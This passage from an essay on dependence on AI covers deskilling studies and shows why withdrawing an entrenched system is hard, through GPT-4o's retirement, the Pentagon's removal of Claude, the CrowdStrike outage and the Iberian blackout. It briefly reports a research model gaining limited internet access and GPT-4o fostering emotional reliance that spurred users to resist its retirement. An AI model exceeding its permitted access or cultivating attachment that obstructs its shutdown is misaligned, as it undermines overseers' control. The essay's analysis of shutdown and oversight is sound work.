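Every doctor went through the phases in the same order and there was no comparison group, so beginners' ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden some deskilling. This is less of a problem for the experienced doctors, whose results make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) also found no decline in detection during examinations without AI, using data from 4,712 matched patients over three years at one hospital. That hospital had installed the software in only half of its rooms, which may have kept its doctors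 in practice. Together, these studies give little support to the idea that AI quickly ruins an expert's ability to spot adenomas, but none of them tested doctors who had worked for years with the software always on.

### Whether AI help stops people from learning

Someone who is still learning has less skill to lose than an expert, but more that they could fail to learn. Researchers can study this by giving AI to a random half of the participants and then testing everyone without it.

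*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students who had GPT-4 did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse on the exam that followed, which everyone took without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions did less harm.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. In their first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants were given a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had been given the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved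 74% and skipped 11%.

The first experiment excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, a flawed screen because weak participants could pass it by copying the chatbot's answers. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened everyone with a pretest instead. The gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%.

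These results may reflect missed practice and low effort more than lost skill. The comparison group had just warmed up by doing a dozen problems unaided and seeing the correct solution after each mistake. Participants also weren't paid according to how many answers they got right, and those who had just lost a tool that gave them answers may not have felt like doing fractions. Liu and colleagues propose that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder and the next request for help more tempting. That could matter a great deal over years, but they tested people immediately and can't say whether the effect lasts until the next day.

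Professionals can miss out on learning too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards.

Other experiments found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay about it. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the rest, who scored 56.3%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that people who had used AI on a task did worse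 when answering questions about that task without AI, though the questions came immediately and did not require them to do a new task.

How people use the AI probably explains part of the disagreement. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI explain ideas kept their gains, while those who had it write for them lost the improvement in their essays once they no longer had AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in learning.

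The longer-term evidence is conflicting and does not come from randomised trials. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for up to 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months, compared with students who never used it. The losses were mainly among the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework suspiciously fast. But students chose when to start using AI and reported the date themselves, and those who were about to fall behind may have been more likely to start. The estimated loss of 1.4 standard deviations is also extremely large for education research.

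Huntington-Klein (2026), in *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance*, used the drop in ChatGPT use over the summer holidays to identify areas where students use it heavily, and found no meaningful effect on average test scores. Gains for some students could offset harm to others in that average, but they would be unlikely to offset losses as large and widespread as those in China.

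### When the chatbot disappears

In the spring of 2023, an intervention by Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. Researchers used this as a natural experiment, comparing programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe using records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. With a larger sample, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found that less experienced users briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 users over four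 months and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and that novices benefited most from having it.

The findings about novices contradict each other. Bonabi and colleagues attribute this to Kreitmeir and Raschky comparing only the four days on either side of the ban, when software projects take longer than that. They may be right, but a result that reverses depending on the length of the period studied isn't strong evidence.

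None of these studies measured dependence. ChatGPT was only about four months old, so Italian programmers had had little time to forget how to work without it. A 6.4% fall shows that they lost a useful tool, a drop from A toward R, but not whether they did worse than before they had it. The quick recovery in the earliest study suggests that most did not. Some may have switched to other chatbots or disguised their location, though Bonabi and colleagues think this made little difference.

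For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent chatbot users in South Korea to give up chatbots for four working days. By then, people had had longer to adjust their habits. Participants put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing and found ordinary web searches tiring. One junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". An undergraduate said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Like the teenager with satellite navigation, she has no earlier skill to fall back on.

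They also felt they had little choice but to use chatbots, as Dennett would have expected. One graduate student said, "You're the only one losing out if you don't," and another's professor had told him to use one to get his paperwork over with. But some participants found human colleagues more helpful than the chatbot, and several felt their work was their own again.

Oh and colleagues studied only ten people, recruited them in a way that favored heavy users, and had no comparison group. The participants also knew they would have the chatbots back in four days, so postponing work was a sensible plan rather than a symptom of dependence. The diaries show how dependence feels to some people, but not how common it is or whether their abilities had declined.

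### The case for depending on things

Most people in rich countries depend on farmers. If farming stopped, city dwellers would do worse than their foraging ancestors, who knew which plants to eat. Hardly anyone regards this as a reason to go back to foraging, and households that have forgotten how to live without electricity are mostly glad they have. Writing is a similar case. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. The king was probably right about memory, since few people can now recite an epic poem, but literate societies gained science, written law and much else that nobody could keep in their head.

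Handing over a skill also frees time for other things. A computer science graduate student in Oh and colleagues' study decided that, as a researcher rather than a developer, she didn't need to learn to write code entirely by herself. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian programmers took up new programming languages 8.4% less when they lost ChatGPT, so the tool may have been helping them to learn. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the thin evidence of deskilling from AI with a large body of research on previous technologies that suggests the opposite.

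On this view, dependence on something reliable is no defect, and a little arithmetic supports it. If a tool works a fraction a of the time, its users' average performance is aA + (1 − a)R. They do better than before they adopted it when

a > (B − R)/(A − R).

For the delivery driver, the break-even reliability is (80 − 60)/(95 − 60), or about 57%. Satellite navigation works far more often than that, so she is better off depending on it than she was using her atlas.

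The same calculation for colonoscopy shows that the case for accepting dependence rests on the evidence that the tool helps. Suppose we take the Polish fall in detection without AI, from 28.4% to 22.4%, at face value, and assume that AI raises the original rate by the 8 points it added in the randomised trials, to 36.4%. Patients would then gain overall as long as the AI was on for more than 43% of examinations. But if the right figure for A is 25.3%, the rate the Polish centres recorded with AI, detection is worse than before whether the AI is on or off, so patients would lose out however reliable the AI was.

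Averages also don't show whether everyone loses the tool at the same time. If one driver in a thousand has a broken navigation device on any given day, she can ask somebody for directions. If all the devices fail together on one day in a thousand, the average is the same, but ambulance drivers get lost too.

The comparison with farmers is weaker still because city dwellers who can't grow wheat share a country with people who could teach them. If AI took over a skill from everyone who had it, there might be nobody left to teach it.

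### What makes dependence worrying

Dependence is more serious when harm arrives faster than people can recover. A country with full granaries has months to respond to a failed harvest. A driver whose navigation fails has until the next junction to choose a route, though she can pull over and ask. The Italian programmers recovered within days because they still had their skills, whereas a hospital whose doctors had lost theirs would need years to train new doctors.

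A substitute shortens the recovery when a tool fails, as long as the same problem doesn't disable both. A road atlas is less convenient than a second navigation app, but it is a much better backup because it works without a phone or a satellite signal.

Relying on a single supplier is risky even if the tool never fails, because a supplier whose customers can't leave can raise the price or change the terms. Satellite navigation has become safer in this respect because many receivers now use European, Russian and Chinese satellites as well as American ones. No single government can withdraw the service from everybody, although a strong enough jamming signal can still block all the satellites' signals.

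The hardest problem is checking the output. A driver can see that the road ahead ends in a lake. A doctor can recheck a spot that the software marked, but not an adenoma that they both missed. People may not notice their own decline either. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, participants' results with AI consistently overstated how well they did later without it. *AI as Teammate* calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it discusses, because people do worse on tests they used to pass, but the decline is visible only if somebody keeps testing them without the AI.

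Dennett saw nothing wrong with handing mental drudgery to machines, so long as people don't overestimate what the machines understand and manage to keep their own skills alive. He listed these as separate conditions, but losing a skill can also make it harder to meet the first. Checking a route or a diagnosis takes much the same skill as working one out, so people who depend on a machine until they can no longer do the work are badly placed to notice when it has misunderstood the task.

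## Why a tool that people depend on is hard to switch off

People may depend on a machine too much to stop it, even when they notice that it has gone wrong. The best-known statement of this worry comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician turned terrorist whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. The computer scientist and Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which named Kaczynski as its source only on the next page. One of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called Kaczynski's actions murderous but admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning".

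Kaczynski asks readers to suppose that machines can do everything better than people. People would then let machines make more and more of their decisions, because the machines' decisions would bring better results. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complicated for people to make. People would still have an off switch, but they would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Kaczynski does not expect people to hand over power deliberately, or machines to seize it.

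The argument can be judged apart from Kaczynski's crimes, which it does nothing to justify. Its early steps are plausible. Dennett's doctor, who follows a diagnostic machine because it is usually right, makes the same kind of choice as the people in Kaczynski's story. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, gave a reassuring answer to a different prediction, Kurzweil's idea that people would merge with machines. He said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, but Kaczynski expected people to become dependent through the same gradual adjustment.

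The last step of Kaczynski's argument is weaker. He writes about "the machines" as if people had to turn them all off at once, but people usually withdraw one system and leave the rest running. He also doesn't discuss how people could make switching off less disruptive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree with him that an organisation may have the authority and physical access to stop a system and still find it increasingly hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative. But they don't think this is inevitable, since independent backups, staff who still know how to do the work and rehearsed handovers all make stopping less disruptive.

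### When switching off is worth the cost

Suppose that a system, if it keeps running, will cause a harm of size H with probability p. Switching it off has a withdrawal cost C, the total loss until a replacement works. If switching it off is sure to prevent the harm, people should do so when

p × H > C, which is the same as p > C/H.

The ratio C/H is the threshold probability of harm above which switching off is worth it. If the loss is the same every day, C is the daily loss multiplied by the number of days it takes to replace the system. In the illustrative figures below, H is 1,000 in arbitrary units, and the last column assumes that switching off prevents only half of the harm.

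| Loss per day | Days to replace | Withdrawal cost C | Threshold if all harm is prevented | Threshold if half is prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1% | 2% |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 6% | 12% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 60% | None (120%) |

The possible harm is the same in every row. In the first, a 1-in-50 chance of disaster is reason enough to switch the system off. In the last, people who reason correctly would keep running a system with an even chance of causing one. Dependence is a serious problem long before it reaches the extreme case of Kaczynski's "suicide", in which C is at least as large as H and even certain harm would not justify switching off.

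The last column matters because people often can't be sure that switching off will work. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the usual off-switch argument assumes people can spot the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and stop those parts without creating a greater hazard. Even then, stopping the source does not undo harm that has already spread to other systems. If switching off prevents only a fraction s of the harm, the threshold rises to C/(s × H). For the system in the last row, the threshold is 120% when s is one half, so no level of danger would justify withdrawing it.

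People can also stop a system briefly while they investigate. At 10 a day, a three-day halt means a total loss of 30, which lowers the threshold from 60% to 3%. This works only if three days are enough to find and fix the fault. Losses may also be highest in the first few days, because staff have not yet worked out how to manage without the system.

### When one group pays and another faces the danger

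The calculation so far treats everyone as one person weighing her own losses against her own risks. In practice, whoever makes the decision usually bears only some of the losses and some of the risks.

Take the system in the first row, which has a threshold of 1% for society as a whole. Suppose its owner would bear the whole withdrawal cost of 10 but only 5% of the harm, or 50, because the rest would fall on strangers. The owner's threshold is then 10/50, or 20%. If the chance of disaster is between 1% and 20%, the owner has a reason to keep running a system that society would be better off without.

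The mismatch can also make people too quick to switch a system off. Suppose an official who never uses the system in the last row would share 5% of the harm, mostly as blame, and only 1% of the withdrawal cost. Her threshold is 6/50, or 12%, while society's is 60%. Giving the decision to whoever fears the system most would therefore lead to some shutdowns that leave society worse off.

### The two retirements of GPT-4o

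GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for nearly 15 months. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought it back as an option for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the August protest. About 13% described practical dependence, such as working routines built around the model, and about 27% described attachment to it as a companion. One user called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". The posts are good evidence of what the protesters cared about, but they came from only 381 accounts and may not reflect how ordinary users felt.

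*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of the new model's abilities. This fits only some of the posts. Lai's counts imply that 501 posts mentioned attachment, practical dependence or both, and that 192 of these (38%) mentioned practical dependence. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort 61,846 posts made up to March 2026. Wu found that users' reasons for keeping the model included doubts about whether the replacement was adequate. People learn how to get good results from a particular model, and those skills may not carry over to a better one.

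When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said it had reversed the first one because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It argued that its newer models now offered warmth too, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure makes the withdrawal seem less disruptive than it was for the people affected. According to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, the company had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so most ChatGPT users could not have chosen it. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could also be hundreds of thousands of people.

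A few days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to make their own substitute. Developers could still use an older version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Wu notes that OpenAI removed the later, chattier version from the interface too on 17 February.

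Losing the model, then, made almost no difference to nearly everyone but mattered a lot to a few. The first retirement failed because it came without warning and GPT-5 was a poor substitute for what those few valued. The second went ahead despite more protests, after six months in which most people had moved to newer models.

### Removing Claude from the US military

The US defence department demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute had little to do with any fault in Claude, but the removal that followed is an unusually well-documented example of how long it takes to replace an AI system that an organisation has built into its work.

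The department's leaders noticed their dependence only in January 2026. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir, the contractor that hosts Claude on secure military networks, whether the raid had involved its model. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, quotes Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, who feared that the software might go down or refuse an order in the middle of the next operation. He raised this with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the leadership realised they were "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". Until recently, Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified work.

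On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote, according to Fortune (2026), but in the same message he gave the defence department six months to phase it out. A week later, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed exemptions beyond six months for work that was critical to national security and for which "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Her memo covered systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, among others, CBS News reported. Meanwhile, US forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran. Another official estimated that it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to something else, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to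 Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports.

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir called installing a different model "simple". The article explains that the hard part was dealing with everything people had built around Claude. Technicians had to remove each connection separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Staff also had to learn the new model's weaknesses. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

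Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven, its intelligence and targeting platform, and would have to rebuild them. Joe Saunders, who runs a defence software contractor, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

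Claude was also hard to find. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it uses relies on Claude (Breaking Defense, *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026). Sienicki and Sienicki describe this problem as having to localise a process before anyone can interrupt it. The deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. Bureaucracy caused some of the delay. The Air Force took a month and a half to issue its own order, which was less than a page long.

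Even so, the move took less time than Saunders had estimated. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Palantir's had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October, a little over seven months after Trump's order, the department had stopped using Claude, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Michael also said that military users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had good reason to present the change as a success. But he could hardly have done so if no other company could supply a comparable model.

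Davies had warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" if Claude stayed, which is hard to reconcile with leaving it in place for months. Perhaps officials thought the danger was unlikely, or perhaps stopping at once would have cost too much. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an immediate stop costs 600 and prevents a harm of 1,000 that has probability p. A six-month phase-out costs 100 but prevents only half of the harm, because the other half would occur before the system was gone. The immediate stop is then worth 1,000p − 600 and the phase-out 500p − 100. The phase-out beats the immediate stop at any probability below 100%, and it is worth doing once p exceeds 20%. Above that threshold, an organisation this dependent does best to leave slowly, even though it must accept half of the danger.

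### Two halts that took effect quickly

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. Nobody outside the company depended on models still in training, and customers could still use the released ones. The main loss was eleven days of progress in a very competitive industry. OpenAI accepted that loss even though much of the harm from an escaped model would have fallen on other people, so its decision was better than the owner's arithmetic above would predict. But its reputation was also at stake, and a company loses much less by pausing briefly than by giving up a model.

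OpenAI reports that it can now halt the output of a training job within 35 seconds of an order. That figure measures how fast the switch works. With a widely used product, keeping the system off for long would be harder than stopping it quickly.

California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says that nobody was hurt, then suspended driverless freeway rides throughout the country. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's November 2026 article on the company's safety record. Passengers who had used the freeway could take a slower route or a car with a human driver. Because the suspension inconvenienced each of them only a little, fairly modest evidence of danger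 was enough to justify it.

It may have done slightly more harm than it appears to have done. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If the cars are also safer on freeways, and their passengers now travel with human drivers instead, that harm includes some extra injuries.

Whether users had a substitute explains much of the difference between these cases. Waymo's passengers had other ways to travel, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing they were using. The defence department had no second model cleared for classified work, so it had to approve replacements and rebuild its software around them. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic. GPT-4o's users could turn to other chatbots for writing and coding, but those who valued its companionship did not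 see them as replacements. The cases also differ in how dangerous people thought the system was and in who made the decision, so four cases aren't enough to tell exactly how much substitutes matter.

They also provide little evidence about giving up AI altogether, which is closer to what Kaczynski had in mind. In the two longest withdrawals, one AI model mostly replaced another. The military staff who went back to Excel came closest to testing work without AI, and they could switch back because people still knew how to do the work that way. Air Force Times doesn't report how much slower the work was.

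### People who defend a system that does not defend itself

People tried to prevent the withdrawal of GPT-4o and Claude, but there is no sign that either model did anything to prevent it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026), GPT-4o's users threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to OpenAI's investors. More than 20,000 people reportedly signed a petition. In a press release, the #keep4o community (2026) condemned the retirement as the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset".

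Resistance at the defence department was quieter. A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to automate their work. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Anthropic went to court to overturn the ban, but an appeals court ruled against it in late September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Breaking Defense noted that if Anthropic had won, a judge could have made agencies and contractors undo much of the removal.

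No shutdown experiment could reveal this problem with the toaster argument. Even if the machine never resists, people may obstruct its shutdown through lawsuits, petitions and staff delays. A company that owns a profitable system has a motive to protect it, and so do customers who would lose by its removal. Unlike software, these people can vote and hire lawyers, but otherwise it makes little difference to an official who wants the system gone quickly whether the obstruction comes from the software or the people who use it.

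A system's appeal to its users can therefore help keep it running, as a survival drive would, even if the system has no such drive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. GPT-4o is an example. According to Wu, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. If OpenAI was right, GPT-4o's tendency to encourage emotional reliance made it worth retiring and also made some users fight to keep it. Developers who train a model to give answers people like will get some of this effect whether they want it or not.

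The defenders may still be right. Users often know more than the owner about the harm that withdrawing a tool would do, and OpenAI learned from the August protest about a harm it had apparently overlooked. An intelligence analyst who puts off replacing a tool during a war may know better than the official who signed the order what would go wrong without it. But users are poorly placed to judge the danger of keeping a tool, especially when other people would bear most of it.

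People who lose a system know immediately what they have lost, but people spared harm by its withdrawal usually never find out, because the harm doesn't happen. Public arguments about switching a system off therefore tend to include many complaints about the loss and few about the harm of keeping it on, even when that harm is much larger.

This advantage has limits, since both models were eventually removed. Users' protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for six more months, and it isn't clear that officials' delays over Claude made much difference. Protesters who can move to another chatbot and officials whose careers depend on following orders have limited power to resist. A system that most voters relied on every day would have far stronger defenders.

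### Entrenched technologies that societies gave up

One objection is that societies have got rid of technologies that once seemed indispensable, such as leaded petrol. American companies began selling it in 1923 because the lead additive stopped engines from knocking, and its use spread around the world. Doctors warned about it almost from the start. The United States began to restrict the additive in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

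People can give up a technology they depend on, as they did with leaded petrol. For decades, the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, paid for research that played down the danger. It also sued the American government over the first limits, but it lost, and leaded petrol eventually disappeared.

But leaded petrol was phased out only as fast as drivers could switch to unleaded. From the mid-1970s, most new American cars ran on unleaded petrol, and filling stations sold both kinds for years while the older cars wore out. Drivers gave up one ingredient and kept using petrol, much as the defence department gave up one AI model and kept using others. If cars could not have run without lead, withdrawing it would have been far harder, even with the same medical evidence.

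The American phase-out of leaded gasoline took more than 20 years, and children breathed in lead throughout. Each extra year added a similar amount of harm, so even a slow phase-out prevented later harm. An AI system with a serious fault might do most of its damage within days, before anyone had begun to build a replacement. A slow withdrawal would then prevent very little, and people could stop the system without intolerable disruption only if they already had a working substitute.

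## How a society that relies on machines can break down

Systems also stop without anyone deciding to stop them. A power grid can collapse on an ordinary afternoon, and one bad file can crash computers around the world. The harm depends on how much people need the system, how far the fault spreads and how long the repair takes.

A society is fragile if an ordinary disturbance, such as a software error or a broken power line, can cut off an essential service for a long time. Fragility differs from dependence, which is how badly off people would be without a system. A town with only one spring depends on it completely, but if the spring has flowed steadily for centuries, the town's water supply isn't very fragile.

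Average reliability is a poor guide to fragility. Suppose two towns each go without electricity for 96 hours a year, and each has a hospital with enough generator fuel for 48 hours. In one town the power fails 48 times, for two hours each time, and the staff can refuel the generator between outages. In the other it fails once, for four days, and the hospital has no power for the last two days.

### Perrow's two conditions for system accidents

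The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will occasionally have serious accidents even if everyone who runs them is competent. He called these "system accidents" and thought they were most likely in systems that meet two conditions.

Complex interaction and tight coupling can make a technological system prone to breakdown. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part quickly reaches the next because there is no slack to absorb it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, the class can meet next week. An assembly line is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so when it stops, the workers can usually see why. A nuclear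 plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so operators may face a fault they don't understand and have only minutes to work it out.

Perrow's critics point out that either condition is hard to measure before an accident. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control also found organisations that ran such systems for years with very few serious accidents. Perrow's conditions are therefore more useful for explaining why a small fault can escalate than for predicting how often that will happen.

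### When two networks need each other

A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failed part causes others that rely on it to fail. Cascades are especially hard to foresee when they pass between networks run by different people.

Imagine five towns, A to E, each with an electricity substation and a telephone exchange. Each exchange needs power from its town's substation, and each substation shuts down if it stops receiving control signals through its town's exchange. The power plant and the control centre are in A. Power lines run from A to B and C, and from C on to D and E. Telephone cables run from A to B, D and E, and from B on to C.

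Now suppose that B's substation burns out. B's exchange loses power, and C's control signals pass through that exchange, so C's substation shuts down too. D and E then lose their power because it comes through C. The fault has blacked out four of the five towns, though an engineer looking at a map of the power lines would have expected it to affect only B, since no other town gets its electricity through B. A battery that kept B's exchange running until engineers had repaired the substation would have confined the blackout to B, and so would a second cable from A to C.

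Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out how failures spread between two very large networks. *Nature* published the result in 2010. In their model, each node in one network depends on one node in the other, and vice versa. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. They remove some nodes at random and follow the failures back and forth until no more nodes fail.

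Let k be the average number of links per node, and p the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure. If the links are random, a single network holds together when

p > 1/k,

but two interdependent networks hold together only when

p > 2.4554/k.

With four links per node, a single network can lose almost three quarters of its nodes before it falls apart, while a pair of interdependent networks can lose only about 39%.

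The pair also collapses more suddenly. As a single network nears its threshold, its main body shrinks gradually to nothing. In the pair, a fraction 1.2564/k of the nodes (about 31% in this example) still works at the threshold, and a slightly larger initial failure reduces that fraction to zero. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) draws the same contrast between gradual and abrupt breakdown. Operators who judged their safety by how much of the system was still working could have very little warning.

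Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, which are nodes with many links, help a single network survive random failures but lose this advantage when two networks depend on each other. A hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node fails.

These thresholds don't apply directly to any real grid. The model has no batteries or repair crews, every node relies entirely on one partner, and nodes are linked at random, which engineers don't do. The same group later found that if enough nodes can work without a partner, the collapse becomes gradual again. Backups for a moderate number of nodes can therefore prevent a sudden collapse, even if most nodes have none.

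### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which watches Windows computers for signs of an attack. Falcon starts while the computer is still booting, and the company sends it new detection rules over the internet. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one set of rules crashed computers running Falcon.

A new type of rule had 21 input fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. For months this did no harm, because the first rules of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, as did the rules CrowdStrike used in its tests. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a rule that checked the 21st value. Falcon tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. A program that screened new rules had let this one through because it was written as if Falcon supplied 21 values.

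A faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in less than 80 minutes, but many of the computers that had already received it couldn't stay on long enough to download the fix, and staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

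Millions of computers crashed together because they had all received the same file. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, as opposed to one that spreads from computer to computer. The cascade came afterwards, when airlines and hospitals lost computers they needed for their work.

CrowdStrike now releases such rules in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and lets customers choose when to receive them. Its customers may depend on Falcon as much as before, but a similar mistake should now crash far fewer computers.

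### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected from the grid near Granada in southern Spain. Two larger groups of generators disconnected about 20 seconds later. By 12:33:24, the whole electricity system of mainland Spain and Portugal had collapsed, according to the chronology published soon afterwards by ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the most severe blackout on the European power system in over 20 years.

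Excessive voltage caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Many generators help to hold the voltage down, so when some disconnect, it rises. Others then disconnect to avoid damage, and the voltage rises further. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the final report of a 49-member expert panel, gives several reasons why this was not stopped. Many of Spain's wind and solar plants did not adjust to changes in voltage, and some conventional plants did less to control it than the rules required. Operators had equipment that could lower the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand. They had connected about 58% of its capacity and had no time to connect the rest. An automatic defence system cut off some customers, but that measure is meant to correct a shortage of power rather than excessive voltage.

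Both of Perrow's conditions were present. In the half hour before the collapse, operators damped unusual swings in the grid, but their measures also raised the voltage, which is an example of complex interaction. The collapse itself took 27 seconds, which is very tight coupling. The cascade took place within the power grid, so the blackout is not an example of the two-network model. Telephone networks failed later, as the batteries at their masts ran down.

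Restoring the power took far longer than losing it. Operators reconnected a line from France after 11 minutes and one from Morocco after half an hour, and started hydroelectric plants that don't need outside electricity to begin generating. Portugal's two power plants with this ability started only in the late afternoon, after failed attempts. The transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 in Portugal and at about 04:00 in Spain. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00, more than 18 hours after the collapse.

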